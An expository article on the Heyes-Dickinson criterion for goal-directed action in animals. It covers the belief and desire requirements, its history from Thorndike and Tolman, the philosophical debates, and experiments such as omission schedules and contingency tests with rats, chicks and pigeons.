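# What makes an action goal-directed: the requirement of a causal belief about the outcome and a present value for it

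## What the criterion requires

In animal psychology, an action is goal-directed if the animal performs it because it represents the action as causing a certain outcome and currently values that outcome. The experimental psychologists Cecilia Heyes, Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine gave this criterion its best-known form around 1990. It distinguishes behaviour that an animal performs for the sake of the result from behaviour that merely happens to benefit it. Observation alone rarely shows which kind a behaviour is, so psychologists apply the criterion through laboratory tests, and much of the debate over it concerns what those tests can establish.

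The usual example is a hungry rat in a small chamber. Whenever the rat presses a lever, a food pellet drops into a cup. After some training the rat presses briskly and runs to the cup each time. At least three explanations fit what an observer sees:

- The lever attracts the rat. It was in view whenever food arrived, so the sight of it predicts food, and rats tend to approach and handle things that predict food. The rat noses and paws at the lever, the lever goes down, and a pellet arrives. Pressing does produce pellets, but that fact has no part in why the rat presses.
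- Past rewards have tied the movement to the sight of the lever. Each pellet strengthened the connection a little, and now the lever sets off the press. While it presses, the rat represents no pellet at all.
- The rat represents pressing as something that produces pellets, and it wants a pellet now.

Psychologists call the rat's attraction to the lever a Pavlovian response, meaning one that a stimulus elicits because it predicts an outcome (the event that an action produces, here the pellet), whether or not responding helps to obtain that outcome. If the sight of the lever alone triggers a press, the press is a habit, meaning a learned response that a stimulus triggers without any representation of the outcome. A press is goal-directed only if the rat presses because pressing brings pellets and because it wants pellets.

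### From instrumental action to goal-directed action

Sanne de Wit and Dickinson, in *Associative Theories of Goal-Directed Behaviour* (2009), reached the criterion in three steps. First, the action must be instrumental, meaning that it is learned and is controlled by the causal relation between it and its outcome. If a rat has learned to press a lever for pellets, and the pellets then start to arrive only when it leaves the lever alone, instrumental pressing should decline.

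Pavlovian responses do not behave like this. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, described a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food, and that approached and pecked the stimulus whenever it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the bird pecked. At first it kept pecking and lost its food each time. Because the stimulus no longer signalled food, the pecking died away. Once the bird had stopped, food again followed the stimulus, and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through two full cycles of this in 40 trials. If it had been pecking because pecks seemed to bring food, the meals it got by not pecking should have kept it away from the stimulus, but they restored the pecking.

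A habit can pass this step, at least as far as its origin goes, since the rat acquired it only because pressing, and not some other movement, brought food. But the causal relation between pressing and pellets can shape a rat's behaviour without the rat representing it, because pellets that follow presses strengthen pressing. The belief criterion excludes habits because it requires the rat to represent the action as causing the outcome, and this representation to produce the action.

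To meet the belief criterion, an animal must represent the outcome as an effect of its action, not just represent the outcome. Dickinson and Pérez (2018), in *Actions and Habits*, loosen the usual definition of a habit to allow that a sensory expectation of food can trigger habitual responding, as a tone or a light might. On their view, a rat could press with pellets in mind and still fail the criterion, because it does not represent the pellets as an effect of pressing.

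The remaining requirement, the desire criterion, is that the outcome's current value to the agent must govern the action, rather than its value during training. A rat that learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry, and has since eaten its fill of them, should press less even before it has pressed again and found the pellets less rewarding. Experimenters test this by lowering the outcome's value after training (outcome devaluation) and then giving the animal access to the lever.

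The criterion requires both a causal belief and a present value because Pavlovian responses can meet the value condition alone. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that these responses are insensitive to changes in the relation between action and outcome but often decline when the outcome loses its value. For example, a rat that presses a lever only because the lever attracts it may well find the lever less attractive after a large meal. An experimenter who looked only at the effect of the meal would call the pressing goal-directed, although it never depended on what pressing causes. Dickinson and Pérez exclude such cases through the belief criterion itself, which requires the change in value to affect performance through the relation between the action and the outcome.

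An action can also fail the criterion when the animal has the causal belief but the outcome's present value has no influence, and this failure is easier to overlook. A rat might learn that pressing a lever brings pellets, and then press whenever this knowledge comes to mind, as readily after a large meal as before one. It presses, looks at the pellet and leaves it in the cup. Its causal belief is correct and produces the action, but it would be odd to say that the rat presses in order to get pellets. Alec Solway and Matthew Botvinick, two neuroscientists who built a mathematical model of such choices in 2012, state in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference* that an agent needs to know both which actions lead to which outcomes and what those outcomes are worth. A rat that knows only that one lever yields sugar water and another yields pellets has no reason to choose either.

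An action that fails the criterion is not automatically a habit. Balleine and Dezfouli note that an animal may be confused or forgetful, or may have trouble combining what it believes about an action with what it wants. Its behaviour would then look habitual even though the cause was faulty goal-directed control. Calling an action a habit attributes it to a particular mechanism, and that requires separate evidence.

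### Belief and desire as functional roles

The criterion requires less than the words "belief" and "desire" can suggest. In this literature, a belief is any internal state that represents the action as causing the outcome and helps produce the action for that reason. A desire is any internal state that represents the outcome's present value and likewise helps produce the action. These definitions leave open whether the rat is conscious of either state, and whether it could use its belief about the lever for anything besides pressing it.

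The American psychologist Edward Tolman, whose work influenced much of this, had already explained his terms in the same way. In *A Reply to Professor Guthrie* (1938), he wrote that an "expectation" is just a "set", a readiness for a certain sequence of objects in the environment, and requires neither words nor consciousness.

Philosophers disagree about whether states that fill these roles are beliefs and desires in the full sense. Donald Davidson argued in 1975 that a creature cannot have beliefs without the concept of belief, and cannot have that concept unless it can interpret speech. This would rule out rats, however they performed in the laboratory. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley is more permissive, arguing that animals can have their own reasons for acting, but only reasons that hold in a particular context. A rat might have a reason to press this lever even if it cannot combine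 the thought behind that reason with any of its other thoughts. Researchers can run every test the criterion calls for without settling this dispute, but it affects what they can justifiably conclude from a positive result.

The definition excludes a looser way of talking. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, observes that nobody is misled when people say a laptop is searching its memory for a file, or that politicians escaped a hurricane's wrath. Such talk is convenient shorthand. Heyes and Dickinson wanted to be able to tell when talk of an animal's beliefs and desires is more than shorthand.

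### How outcomes left the theory and came back

The criterion is easiest to understand alongside the theory that it developed against. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut cats in "puzzle boxes" with food in view outside. To get out, a cat had to pull a string, press a lever or push aside a door. At first the cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything for minutes until one of these movements happened to open the box. Over repeated trials the useless movements disappeared and the cats escaped faster. Thorndike saw no sign that the cats understood how the boxes worked.

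Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, summed up this kind of learning in the Law of Effect. When an animal responds to a situation in several ways, the responses closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when it recurs. Discomfort after a response weakens the connection. Thorndike defined satisfaction by behaviour, as a state of affairs that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve.

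Under this law, the animal learns a connection between the situation and the response, and the outcome is not part of what it learns. Thorndike wrote that the relief escape brings "acts only as a premium to the connection". Many of his contemporaries held that the idea of an act, or of its result, tends in itself to produce the act. He set out to show that this principle was not needed to explain the behavior of either people or cats. Hearst remarks that Thorndike's animals did not come to "expect" anything but, loosely speaking, came to feel like making a certain response in a certain place. This is the same as the habit explanation of the rat's lever pressing, but Thorndike meant it to account for all learning.

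Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence developed the stimulus-response approach in the following decades, while Tolman argued that animals act on expectancies about what lies ahead. Blaisdell recounts an experiment from Tolman's laboratory in which rats found bran mash at the end of a maze for nine trials and sunflower seeds, which they like less, on the tenth. On the eleventh trial they ran more slowly than before, and more slowly than rats that had only ever found sunflower seeds. The Law of Effect has trouble explaining this, because nine rewards of the better food should have left the bran-mash rats with the stronger tendency to run, and a single poorer reward should not have reduced it below that of the other rats. The drop is easy to understand if the rats had come to expect bran mash.

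Tolman eventually conceded that his early accounts of what it means for a rat to expect something had been too loose. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, wrote that those accounts implied that a rat expects food at a location if, when hungry and put back on the path where it was trained, it runs down that path. They admitted that this definition made their quarrel with stimulus-response theory purely verbal, because their opponents could call the same thing a response tendency. They proposed a stricter definition, under which a rat that expects food at the location will take the path pointing straight to it when the trained path is blocked and others are available.

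The experimenters then looked for rats that met the stricter definition. Rats learned to cross a round table, go through an alley and follow a route with several turns to a food box. After only five runs of the full route, they blocked the alley and set twelve long paths fanning out from the table. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 took the path ending four inches from where the food box entrance had been, and no other path drew more than nine.

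This is good evidence against a fixed sequence of movements, but weaker evidence for a belief about an action. A lamp had stood just behind the food box, and it was still there in the test. Tolman and his colleagues replied that the rats were not just running at the light, since the two paths on either side of the popular one, where the light looked much the same, drew only five rats between them. But a Pavlovian tendency to approach a lamp that predicts food would also favor the path leading most directly to it. Expecting food at a place is also different from representing an action as the cause of food, which the belief criterion requires.

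Reading the later criterion back into Tolman would be a mistake. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that readers badly distort Tolman's 1948 article on "cognitive maps" when they treat it as an early piece of later cognitive psychology. The 1946 definition is consistent with this argument, since it equates expecting food at a place with a disposition to take the short cut.

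The bran-mash experiment also had a weakness, which Blaisdell identifies in several of the early studies. The rats met the poorer food in the goal box, at the end of the run that the experimenters were measuring, so the new food may have altered the running directly, by the ordinary stimulus-response route, without any expectation. Christopher Adams and Dickinson (1981) avoided this problem by training rats to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, pairing the food with illness to make it repellent. When the rats returned to the lever they were reluctant to press it, although pressing had never been followed by anything bad. Because of results like this, researchers restored the outcome to the theory as part of what an animal learns. Hull and Tolman had offered rival accounts of behaviour in general, but researchers now mostly hold that one animal is capable of both habitual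 and goal-directed control, and ask which of them is responsible for a given action.

### A narrower use than the everyday one

The criterion is much stricter than ordinary usage, in which almost anything that reliably brings an animal to a useful end is goal-directed. Older definitions that appeal to persistence and flexibility come close to the ordinary usage. A moth flying into a flame looks as if it is seeking the flame, but, as Blaisdell notes, a simple innate reaction to light explains the flight. Learned behaviour can also look goal-directed without meeting the criterion. In a 1908 experiment by Harvey Carr and John Watson, rats that knew a maze well seemed to be running to get to the food, but when the experimenters shortened an alley, the rats ran into the end wall.

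Approaching food therefore does not by itself show that an action is goal-directed, because a Pavlovian response to food, or to a signal for food, also takes the form of approach. Reaching for an object raises a similar problem. If a person's hand follows a cup that someone else moves, the cup's position controls the reach. This does not establish whether the person represents the reach as a way of getting the cup, or whether they would stop reaching if the cup lost its appeal.

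Accurate performance of instructed key presses does not show that they are goal-directed, although psychologists often treat them as model cases of voluntary action. A volunteer agrees to press the left key for a green light and the right key for a red one, and does so without error for half an hour. The rule links a stimulus to a response, and often the press has no significant outcome beyond the start of the next trial. The volunteer surely had a reason for taking part, perhaps the payment, but each light could simply trigger its key press, as the lever triggers the press in a rat with a habit. To show that the individual presses are goal-directed, an experimenter would have to give them an outcome, and then test whether the volunteer presses because they believe the press produces that outcome and they value it at that moment.

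## The argument from belief-desire explanation

In their 1990 paper *The Intentionality of Animal Action*, Heyes and Dickinson based the belief and desire criteria on a view of how beliefs and desires explain actions. Intentionality, in the philosophical sense, is the property of being about something. A belief that a lever brings pellets is about the lever and the pellets, and its content is what it represents. An intentional explanation explains an act by citing mental states with content.

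In 1995 they restated their thesis: nobody should give an intentional explanation of an animal's action without experimental evidence that an instrumental belief and a desire, interacting rationally, produced it. An instrumental belief is a belief about what an action brings about. Set out as numbered premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who explains an act by mental states with content is claiming that the act was rational given that content.
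2. The content that makes an act rational is an instrumental belief that the act causes access to some outcome, together with a desire for that outcome.
3. An intentional explanation of an act is therefore correct only if such a belief and desire produced the act.
4. Behaviour that suits an animal's usual surroundings does not show that they did, because processes without beliefs or desires can produce the same behaviour there.
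5. So the explanation needs support from experiments in which the belief and desire would lead the animal to do one thing and those other processes would lead it to do another.

Heyes and Dickinson write the belief as cause(R, access(O)), where R is the response and O the outcome. "Access" fits because pressing the lever only puts a pellet within reach, and the rat still has to go and eat it.

### Practical inference

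Suppose a rat can press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for pellets. The rat wants pellets and believes that pulling the chain causes pellets to arrive, so it pulls the chain. Philosophers use the term "practical inference" for this step from a desire and an instrumental belief to an act.

Pulling the chain is rational because the rat wants pellets and believes that pulling the chain brings them. If it had wanted sugar water, and had known what the lever did, it would have pressed the lever. If it had wrongly believed that the lever brought pellets, it would have pressed the lever for that reason. If it had wanted neither food nor drink, its beliefs would have given it no reason to do anything. Someone who explains the chain-pulling by this belief and this desire is committed to all of these predictions, which experimenters can test. *What Behaviour is About* (Chappell, 2005) cites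 the 1990 paper for the point that intentional explanations, like other causal explanations, have implications about what would have happened otherwise.

Beliefs and desires also have effects that are not inferences. A man who badly wants a job and believes that the next ten minutes will decide whether he gets it may start to sweat. His belief and desire cause the sweating, but he does not sweat in order to get the job. Nothing he believes or wants gives him a reason to sweat, so his sweating does not have the kind of explanation that the argument is about.

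Practical inference does not require understanding why the means works. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett observes in *How to read minds in behavior* (1991) that most human beliefs about means and ends, across the centuries, have rested on nothing more than past experience. A rat could likewise believe that the chain brings pellets without knowing how. Even if Thorndike's cats did not understand their puzzle boxes, they may still have believed that pulling the string would get them out.

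### Why useful behaviour is weak evidence

As Chappell describes, ants that carry dead nest-mates out of the nest are responding to oleic acid, a chemical that forms as a corpse decays. If someone daubs the acid on bits of paper or on live ants, the other ants carry those away too. It is still easy to construct a practical inference for the removal of corpses, which keeps the nest clean: the ants want a clean nest, they believe that removing corpses will keep it clean, and so they remove them.

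Chappell thinks the behaviour is still about corpses in one sense. If oleic acid had been a poor sign of a corpse, ants would probably have evolved to respond to a better one. This explanation of why ants have the disposition mentions a goal, but no ant represents that goal. Heyes and Dickinson make the same distinction. They argue that an intentional explanation depends on the rationality of the individual animal's psychological processes, and that evolution can make behaviour fit its circumstances without any rational process in the animal.

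In an undisturbed nest, an observer would struggle to tell the two explanations apart, because most things there that smell of oleic acid are corpses. The better evolution has fitted a behaviour to its normal setting, the more rational the behaviour looks in that setting, whatever produces it. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that experimenters have to change the setting so that the usual relations between events no longer hold. Learning creates the same difficulty. A rat that presses a lever out of habit looks rational as long as the lever delivers pellets and the rat is hungry.

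The daubed ants do not quite provide the test that the argument needs. An ant that drags off a struggling nest-mate might mistakenly believe that it is dead, and acting on a false belief is still acting on a belief. Chappell replies that an ant with only one cue cannot discover such a mistake, so there is little reason to credit it with the idea of a corpse. This reply is reasonable but concerns how the ant classifies things, while Heyes and Dickinson ask whether the ant represents carrying as a means to anything. To find out, an experimenter would have to change what carrying achieves, or how much the ant values the result, and see whether the ant still does it.

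### Griffin, Dennett and Bennett

Donald Griffin, a biologist who studied animal behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had already argued that scientists should speak more freely of what animals believe and want. Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, observed that readers often took Dennett to be supplying the philosophy behind Griffin's views. Griffin and Dennett recommended similar research in many respects, but they made very different claims about what this intentional language does.

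Griffin held that many animals think consciously and that their conscious thoughts cause their behaviour. He collected examples that seemed to show this. The caddis fly larva builds a case around itself by cutting rectangles of leaf and binding them with silk in a staggered pattern. If someone trims the front of a finished case to a smooth edge, the larva cuts pieces in new shapes and restores the pattern. Griffin thought this flexibility suggested intentional action. He wanted scientists to presume that animals are conscious, and to put the burden of proof on anyone who denied it.

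Heyes objected that belief-desire explanations are too plausible. In a 1944 study, people even attributed intentions to triangles and circles moving in a film. Collecting more animal examples does little to help, because each counts as evidence only if we assume that an animal is conscious to the extent that it behaves like a conscious person. The larva illustrates why Heyes and Dickinson wanted a different kind of evidence. Someone did change its circumstances, but larvae may well have had to repair damaged cases throughout their evolutionary history. If so, the repair is just another example of behaviour that fits its usual setting.

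Dennett's proposal does not depend on consciousness. He recommended that ethologists adopt the "intentional stance", which means treating an animal as rational and predicting what it will do from the beliefs and desires they attribute to it. If the predictions come true, the attribution is a useful description of what the animal can do, but it does not explain the behaviour. Dennett left explanation to specialists in artificial intelligence and information processing. He treats rationality as an assumption that an observer makes to get predictions, whereas Heyes and Dickinson treat it as a hypothesis about how a particular act came about. That hypothesis can be false even when the predictions are good. For example, an observer who assumed that ants want hygiene would predict their behaviour very well in the undisturbed nest.

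Heyes found that Dennett's two guidelines for using the intentional stance can conflict. Dennett advised using it when there is reason to think that selection has designed the system well, but only as a last resort, when no more basic explanation is available. Bees, for example, remove their dead in much the same way as ants do. Selection produced this behaviour, which favours using the stance, but oleic acid provides a more basic explanation, which counts against it. Dennett preferred the chemical explanation. Yet he also rejected intentional descriptions of complex behaviour that animals learn in the laboratory, even though selection processes shape that behaviour and it is often hard to explain in any other way. Heyes could find no principle behind both verdicts. The second would exclude the lever-pressing rat, which became the central case for Heyes and Dickinson.

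The philosopher Colin Allen thought this criticism of Dennett somewhat harsh. In *Intentionality* (2001), he agreed that philosophy is most useful to this field when it suggests research, but pointed out that Dennett had suggested specific experiments. That point does not affect Heyes's main complaint, which was that neither Dennett nor Griffin gave adequate guidance on when to withhold intentional language. The 1990 criterion provides some guidance on this.

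Bennett's position is closer to that of Heyes and Dickinson. He argues that beliefs affect behaviour only in combination with desires, so we cannot infer either from an animal's behaviour without assuming something about the other. If an animal climbs a tree, it may want food and think that the treetop is edible, or it may want to get warm and think that there is a fire up there. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) called making up a new belief-desire pair for each act a "libertine procedure", since pairs chosen this way predict nothing. He proposed two constraints. An animal's beliefs must vary systematically with what it senses, and its desires must stay fairly constant unless something observable, such as a large meal, changes them.

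Bennett also gave a rule for deciding whether to attribute beliefs at all. If an animal waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, the chemical fully explains the behavior, and attributing beliefs about food adds nothing. Attributing a belief about getting food is justified when the occasions on which the animal acts share no single kind of stimulus, but all resemble situations in which it can get food by acting.

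In the 1991 article, Bennett agreed with the 1990 argument on two points. He treated beliefs about means and ends as basic. An animal's belief that a predator is nearby can explain its alarm call only if the animal also wants its companions to be safe and thinks that calling is a way to make them safe. He also conjectured that definitive answers would always require experiments.

The disagreement is over whether beliefs and desires cause behaviour. Bennett thought that the causes are neural, and that beliefs and desires explain behaviour in another way, by revealing patterns that a neural account would miss. Running, climbing and lying still may have little in common in the brain, but they can all be ways of escaping a predator. He imagined discovering that an animal's apparently intelligent behaviour came from thousands of distinct mechanisms, each linking one input to one output, with no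 single item responsible for the overall pattern. He was sometimes strongly inclined to say that the animal had the belief anyway. By the belief criterion this would be a mistake, because none of those mechanisms need involve a representation that the act causes the outcome. Heyes and Dickinson's argument requires the belief and the desire to be among the causes of the act, so it loses its force for anyone who thinks, as Bennett did, that they explain behaviour without causing it.

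The two approaches can also lead to different conclusions about the rat. A rat in a bare chamber presses the same lever every time, so one kind of stimulus is present whenever it presses. Bennett's rule assumes, for simplicity, that the animal's goals do not change, and on that assumption the pressing is no evidence that the rat has a belief about food. Heyes and Dickinson can keep the lever the same and change what the rat wants. If the rat then presses less, the sight of the lever alone cannot explain the difference.

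### Allen and Bekoff's objections

*Cognitive Ethology and the Intentionality of Animal Behavior* (1995), by Allen and the ethologist Marc Bekoff, criticised the argument, and Heyes and Dickinson replied in the same issue of the journal. Part of the exchange concerned tests like the one in which the pigeon loses food by pecking. The more general objections concern whether such experiments can settle anything, whether they suit the animals, and whether practical inference should be so central.

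Allen and Bekoff argued that no one can test the attribution of a single belief in isolation. The point goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that scientists test a hypothesis together with many background assumptions, and so can always protect it by revising one of those assumptions. If a rat keeps pressing a lever after a large meal, its desire for food may play no part in the pressing, or the meal may not have been large enough to remove that desire.

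Heyes and Dickinson accepted this, and replied that they had never assumed otherwise. They had offered the criteria for their practical value, and had said in 1990 that a negative result might only mean that the experimenter had manipulated the wrong thing. In their example, making rats thirsty instead of hungry does not change how they work for sugar water, because they have not yet consumed it while thirsty. The objection therefore does not refute the argument, but it affects how to read the results. One failed test is weak evidence that an action is not intentional. A single positive result is also weak evidence, since a rat that presses less after a meal may just find the lever less attractive. Researchers need several tests, each of which rules out an explanation that the others leave open.

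Heyes and Dickinson agreed that there is no fixed rule for when scientists should give up a theory. But they thought that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, was a special case, because people find it so hard to stop using it. People are inclined to talk about what a plant wants when a sunflower turns towards the light or a mimosa leaf folds at a touch. Heyes and Dickinson therefore argued that anyone who holds that animals really have beliefs and desires should be able to specify conditions under which an intentional explanation would be unacceptable, and they complained that Allen and Bekoff had not specified any.

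This demand is fair, and it is the strongest part of the reply. But it does not clearly favour their own criterion over others, because other people can meet it too. Under Bennett's rule, researchers should stop attributing the belief if a single kind of stimulus accounts for all the behaviour. Allen himself had proposed a suitable test with Marc Hauser in 1991. As Chappell reports it, an animal that has recognised another's death should change its response to stimuli that would normally make it respond to that other animal. Allen and Hauser applied the idea to the distress calls of infant vervet monkeys. If a monkey that had recognised an infant's death reacted to the infant's call just as before, that would count against the attribution.

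The monkey test also lends some support to Heyes and Dickinson. A monkey that knows the infant is dead should respond differently to its call, presumably because responding is a way of helping the infant, and there is no longer an infant to help. Without some assumption about what the response is for, it is hard to say what the belief should lead the monkey to do.

The second general objection was that the method takes too little account of animals' evolutionary history and natural ecology. Bekoff and Allen (1997), in *Cognitive Ethology*, explain that because natural selection shaped animals' abilities in particular environments, ethologists prefer to observe and experiment in conditions as close to those environments as possible. Heyes and Dickinson replied that in these conditions, behaviour that isn't caused by beliefs will look rational. Their reply seems right if the aim is to find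 out what produces an act. Jamieson and Bekoff, in *On Aims and Methods of Cognitive Ethology*, recall that the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four problems about behaviour: its causation, its survival value, its evolution and its development in the individual. Heyes and Dickinson take an intentional explanation to concern causation, and showing that a behaviour has survival value does not show what causes it.

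But the reply requires only that experimenters break the usual relation between an act and its outcome. They could do that without levers and chambers, even in a forest, if they could control enough of what happened there. Ecology also matters when interpreting failures. An animal might represent the effects of its actions when it forages for its normal food, but not when it uses a device unlike anything its species has encountered. An experimenter who tested it only with the device would then draw the wrong conclusion about its foraging. Knowing how the animal lives helps experimenters choose which actions and outcomes to test, though it cannot replace the test.

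Allen and Bekoff also denied that mental states with content must affect behaviour through practical inference. They had in mind states such as a predator's "search image", a representation that helps it spot its prey, and a bee's "cognitive map" of its surroundings. If they are right, an act could fail both criteria and still be good evidence of a mental state.

Heyes and Dickinson conceded that intentional states may well cause acts that are not rational in the light of their content, as with the man who sweats. But they argued that such acts give no evidence that the state has content, because a representation can affect behaviour through properties that have nothing to do with what it represents, much as a folded road map can stop a table from wobbling. They saw no way to establish that a bee's map is a map for the bee, and not just for the scientist who describes it, unless it can control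 behaviour that makes sense given what the map represents.

This concession makes the opening premise, which ties explanation by mental content to rationality, safer as a claim about evidence than as a claim about what mental states can do. An animal whose acts all failed the criterion might still have beliefs and desires, though those acts would not justify anyone in saying so. The concession also lets researchers explain more behaviour by belief and desire than the original thesis suggests. Once experiments have shown that a rat believes that a lever brings pellets and wants pellets, a researcher could reasonably cite the same belief and desire to explain why the rat becomes agitated when the lever appears, even though the agitation would be poor evidence for the belief.

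Allen later added a reason for not treating any such criterion as final. Early chemists identified gold by its density, hardness, colour and reactivity. These properties helped them choose which samples to compare, but defining gold by them would have been premature, since gold might have turned out, like carbon, to occur in more than one form. The comparative work led to an understanding of atomic structure, which then changed the concept of gold. Allen recommends treating philosophical accounts of intentionality in the same way, as starting points that research may revise or abandon. Heyes and Dickinson's criterion can serve as such a starting point, provided that researchers use it to identify one form of control over action and not to define what having a mind involves. Heyes and Dickinson were cautious in their 1990 paper about what lay behind that form of control. Dittrich (1999), in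 *More Mysteries About Consciousness?*, a review of the volume that reprinted the paper, quotes its closing statement that explaining the intentionality of instrumental action by psychological mechanisms "must at present remain an open question".

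## Testing whether the causal relation controls the action

In ordinary training, pressing the lever causes food and the sight of the lever predicts food, so either relation could keep a rat pressing. To find out which one does, experimenters change what the movement causes while keeping the signals for food as constant as they can.

### Food that moves away

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested chicks in a runway where food moved away as they walked towards it. Forty hungry chicks, a few days old, first learned to eat from a cup in the runway. A motor then moved the cup in whichever direction the chick walked. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so walking 10 centimetres towards it widened the gap by 10 centimetres, and walking 10 centimetres away narrowed the gap by the same amount. For the other chicks, the cup moved only half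 as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it, but this took longer than if the cup had stayed still.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the rest all their visible surroundings moved with it. Where approaching worked, the chicks reached the cup on 99% of trials if it moved alone and 94% if the surroundings moved too. Where approaching drove the cup away, they reached it on only 35% and 22% of trials. Even these low figures overstate how well they did, because a chick moved to a more distant starting point only after four successes in a row, and half of those in the worst group never got beyond the nearest one, 7.6 centimetres from the cup. When Hershberger switched the tracking device off so that the cup stayed still, every group succeeded on at least 96% of trials.

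If the chicks had approached the cup because they believed that approaching would get them food, ten days of watching it recede should have weakened the belief. Most of them kept chasing it. One chick found a way to reach the food. It stood side-on to the cup with its neck stretched up, sidestepped until a piece of glitter tape above the cup was straight in front of it, then lowered its head and ate. It failed on only 6 of its last 60 trials, but if it lowered its head too early or too late, it chased the cup away like the others.

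When only the cup moved, the glitter tape stayed on the alley wall and marked the place where chick and cup would meet. Nearly all of these chicks learned to walk to the tape, at least for a while. But as they improved, they began turning towards the cup too soon, which sent it away again. By the ninth day they were doing worse than the chicks whose surroundings moved.

Hershberger explained these results with the theory he was testing, not as Pavlovian responses. In that theory, an animal selects something it wants to see, such as the cup looming larger, and its muscles automatically reduce the difference between that and what it does see. In the reversed runway, each correction increased the difference. Under this interpretation the chick has a goal of a sort, but, as in the Pavlovian interpretation, it does not select its steps for what they bring about. We can't conclude much about older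 animals from either interpretation, because these chicks had spent almost their whole lives in small cages and had barely walked anywhere.

### The dispute over omission schedules

Under an omission schedule, a response cancels food that would otherwise have arrived. The pigeon that lost its meals by pecking a signal for food was on such a schedule, and its behaviour is harder to reconcile with a causal belief than the chicks' behaviour. Its pecking faded when the signal stopped predicting food and returned when food followed the signal again. According to Heyes and Dickinson, this cycle often continues indefinitely.

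They described the cycle in reply to an objection from Allen and Bekoff. Hershberger's chicks got food on roughly 30% of trials, which Allen and Bekoff suggested might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching the bowl brings food. An angler who lands a fish on three casts in ten has no reason to doubt that casting catches fish. On this view, the chicks' belief was reasonable, and they had simply failed to notice that doing the opposite worked better.

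The pigeon's cycle counts against this, because pecking never produced a reward under the omission schedule. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that the bird did not lack experience with the better strategy of not pecking, since the success of that strategy restored the pecking.

The reply works well for the pigeon. A defender could say that the bird still believed, from earlier training, that pecking brings food whenever food is available, and took each free meal as a sign that the supply was back. But the bird would have had to keep that belief through one cancelled meal after another.

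Heyes and Dickinson did not show that the chicks went through the same cycle, but the layout of the runway suggests a similar answer. Chick and cup could come level at only one point, and a chick had to walk away from the cup to get there, so the successes that Allen and Bekoff cited were mostly rewards for withdrawing. However, Hershberger noticed that a chasing chick sometimes snatched a beakful of food as the cup pulled away. Chasing was therefore occasionally rewarded, and the objection still partly applies to the chicks.

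### Rewarding opposite movements

Omission schedules are most informative when the animal keeps responding. If it stops, it may have done so only because the signal no longer comes before food, which is also why the pigeon's pecking faded in each cycle. The bidirectional test can give stronger evidence that the causal relation controls the action. The experimenter keeps the stimuli the same and rewards one movement in some animals and the opposite movement in others, or rewards first one and then the other in the same animal.

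In 1932 G. C. Grindley trained guinea pigs to turn their heads when a buzzer sounded, rewarding them with a piece of carrot. Some had to turn left and others right. The buzzer predicted carrot equally well in both cases, so if the turning had been a Pavlovian response to the buzzer, all the animals should have turned the same way. Instead they learned to turn whichever way earned the carrot. Dickinson and colleagues (1996) found the corresponding result with rats that could push a pole left or right.

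Scott (1982), in *A Model of Response-Reinforcer Contingency*, describes an apparatus that extends the idea to every direction. Davis and Platt hung a weighted steel rod from the ceiling of a chamber, and rats could push it in any direction. When food did not depend on the direction of the push, the rats' initial preferences for particular directions grew no stronger. When only the pushes closest to a target direction earned food, the pushes soon clustered around the target. Scott then mixed the two kinds of trial in different proportions. The rats' pushes gathered more closely around the target as the proportion of trials in which food depended on direction increased.

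The stimuli are hard to hold perfectly constant in these tests because the movement itself changes what the animal sees. A guinea pig that turns its head gets a different view. If pushing a rod to the left earns food, a rat sees the rod on the left just before food and might come to approach it in that position. This Pavlovian explanation is more strained than the one for the pigeon, but a bidirectional result alone does not rule it out.

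Several of the most familiar behaviours in the field have not passed the test in their usual form. Most of Hershberger's chicks could not learn to do the opposite of approaching visible food. When rats run along an alley to a food box, experimenters normally reward only running towards the food. A pigeon's peck at a lighted disc has no obvious opposite, and its behaviour under omission looks Pavlovian. The rat's lever press is also unproven by this standard, because an ordinary lever only goes down, so the rat cannot be rewarded for lifting it. Psychologists have mostly used a different method to show that lever pressing is instrumental.

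### Making the action unnecessary

This method leaves the action as effective as before but makes the outcome just as likely without it. The contingency between an action and an outcome is the difference between two probabilities:

contingency = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

The action makes the outcome more likely if the contingency is positive and less likely if it is negative, as on an omission schedule. If the contingency is zero, the action makes no difference to the outcome's likelihood, even if the outcome often follows the action.

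Hammond (1980) found a way to control both probabilities while a rat was free to press at any time. He divided each session into unsignaled one-second periods. If the rat pressed at least once in a period, it received a water reward with one probability, and if it did not press, it received one with another probability. These probabilities were 0.05 and 0 at first, and he then raised the second to 0.05.

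Suppose a rat presses in 15 of every 60 seconds. During training it earns 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 rewards a minute, and if it stops pressing it gets none. After the change it gets the same 0.75 from pressing and another 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 free, for a total of 3 a minute. If it stops pressing, it still gets 60 × 0.05 = 3.

According to Scott's account, all the rats pressed much less after the change but did not stop completely. A press was still as likely to produce a reward as before, so the decline was not extinction, in which a response fades because it no longer earns anything. Hammond also gave some rats a negative contingency, under which reward came only in seconds without a press, and this reduced pressing much further. In other rats he compared a weakened contingency (0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04) with a contingency of zero. The zero contingency reduced pressing more, though the two groups overlapped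 considerably.

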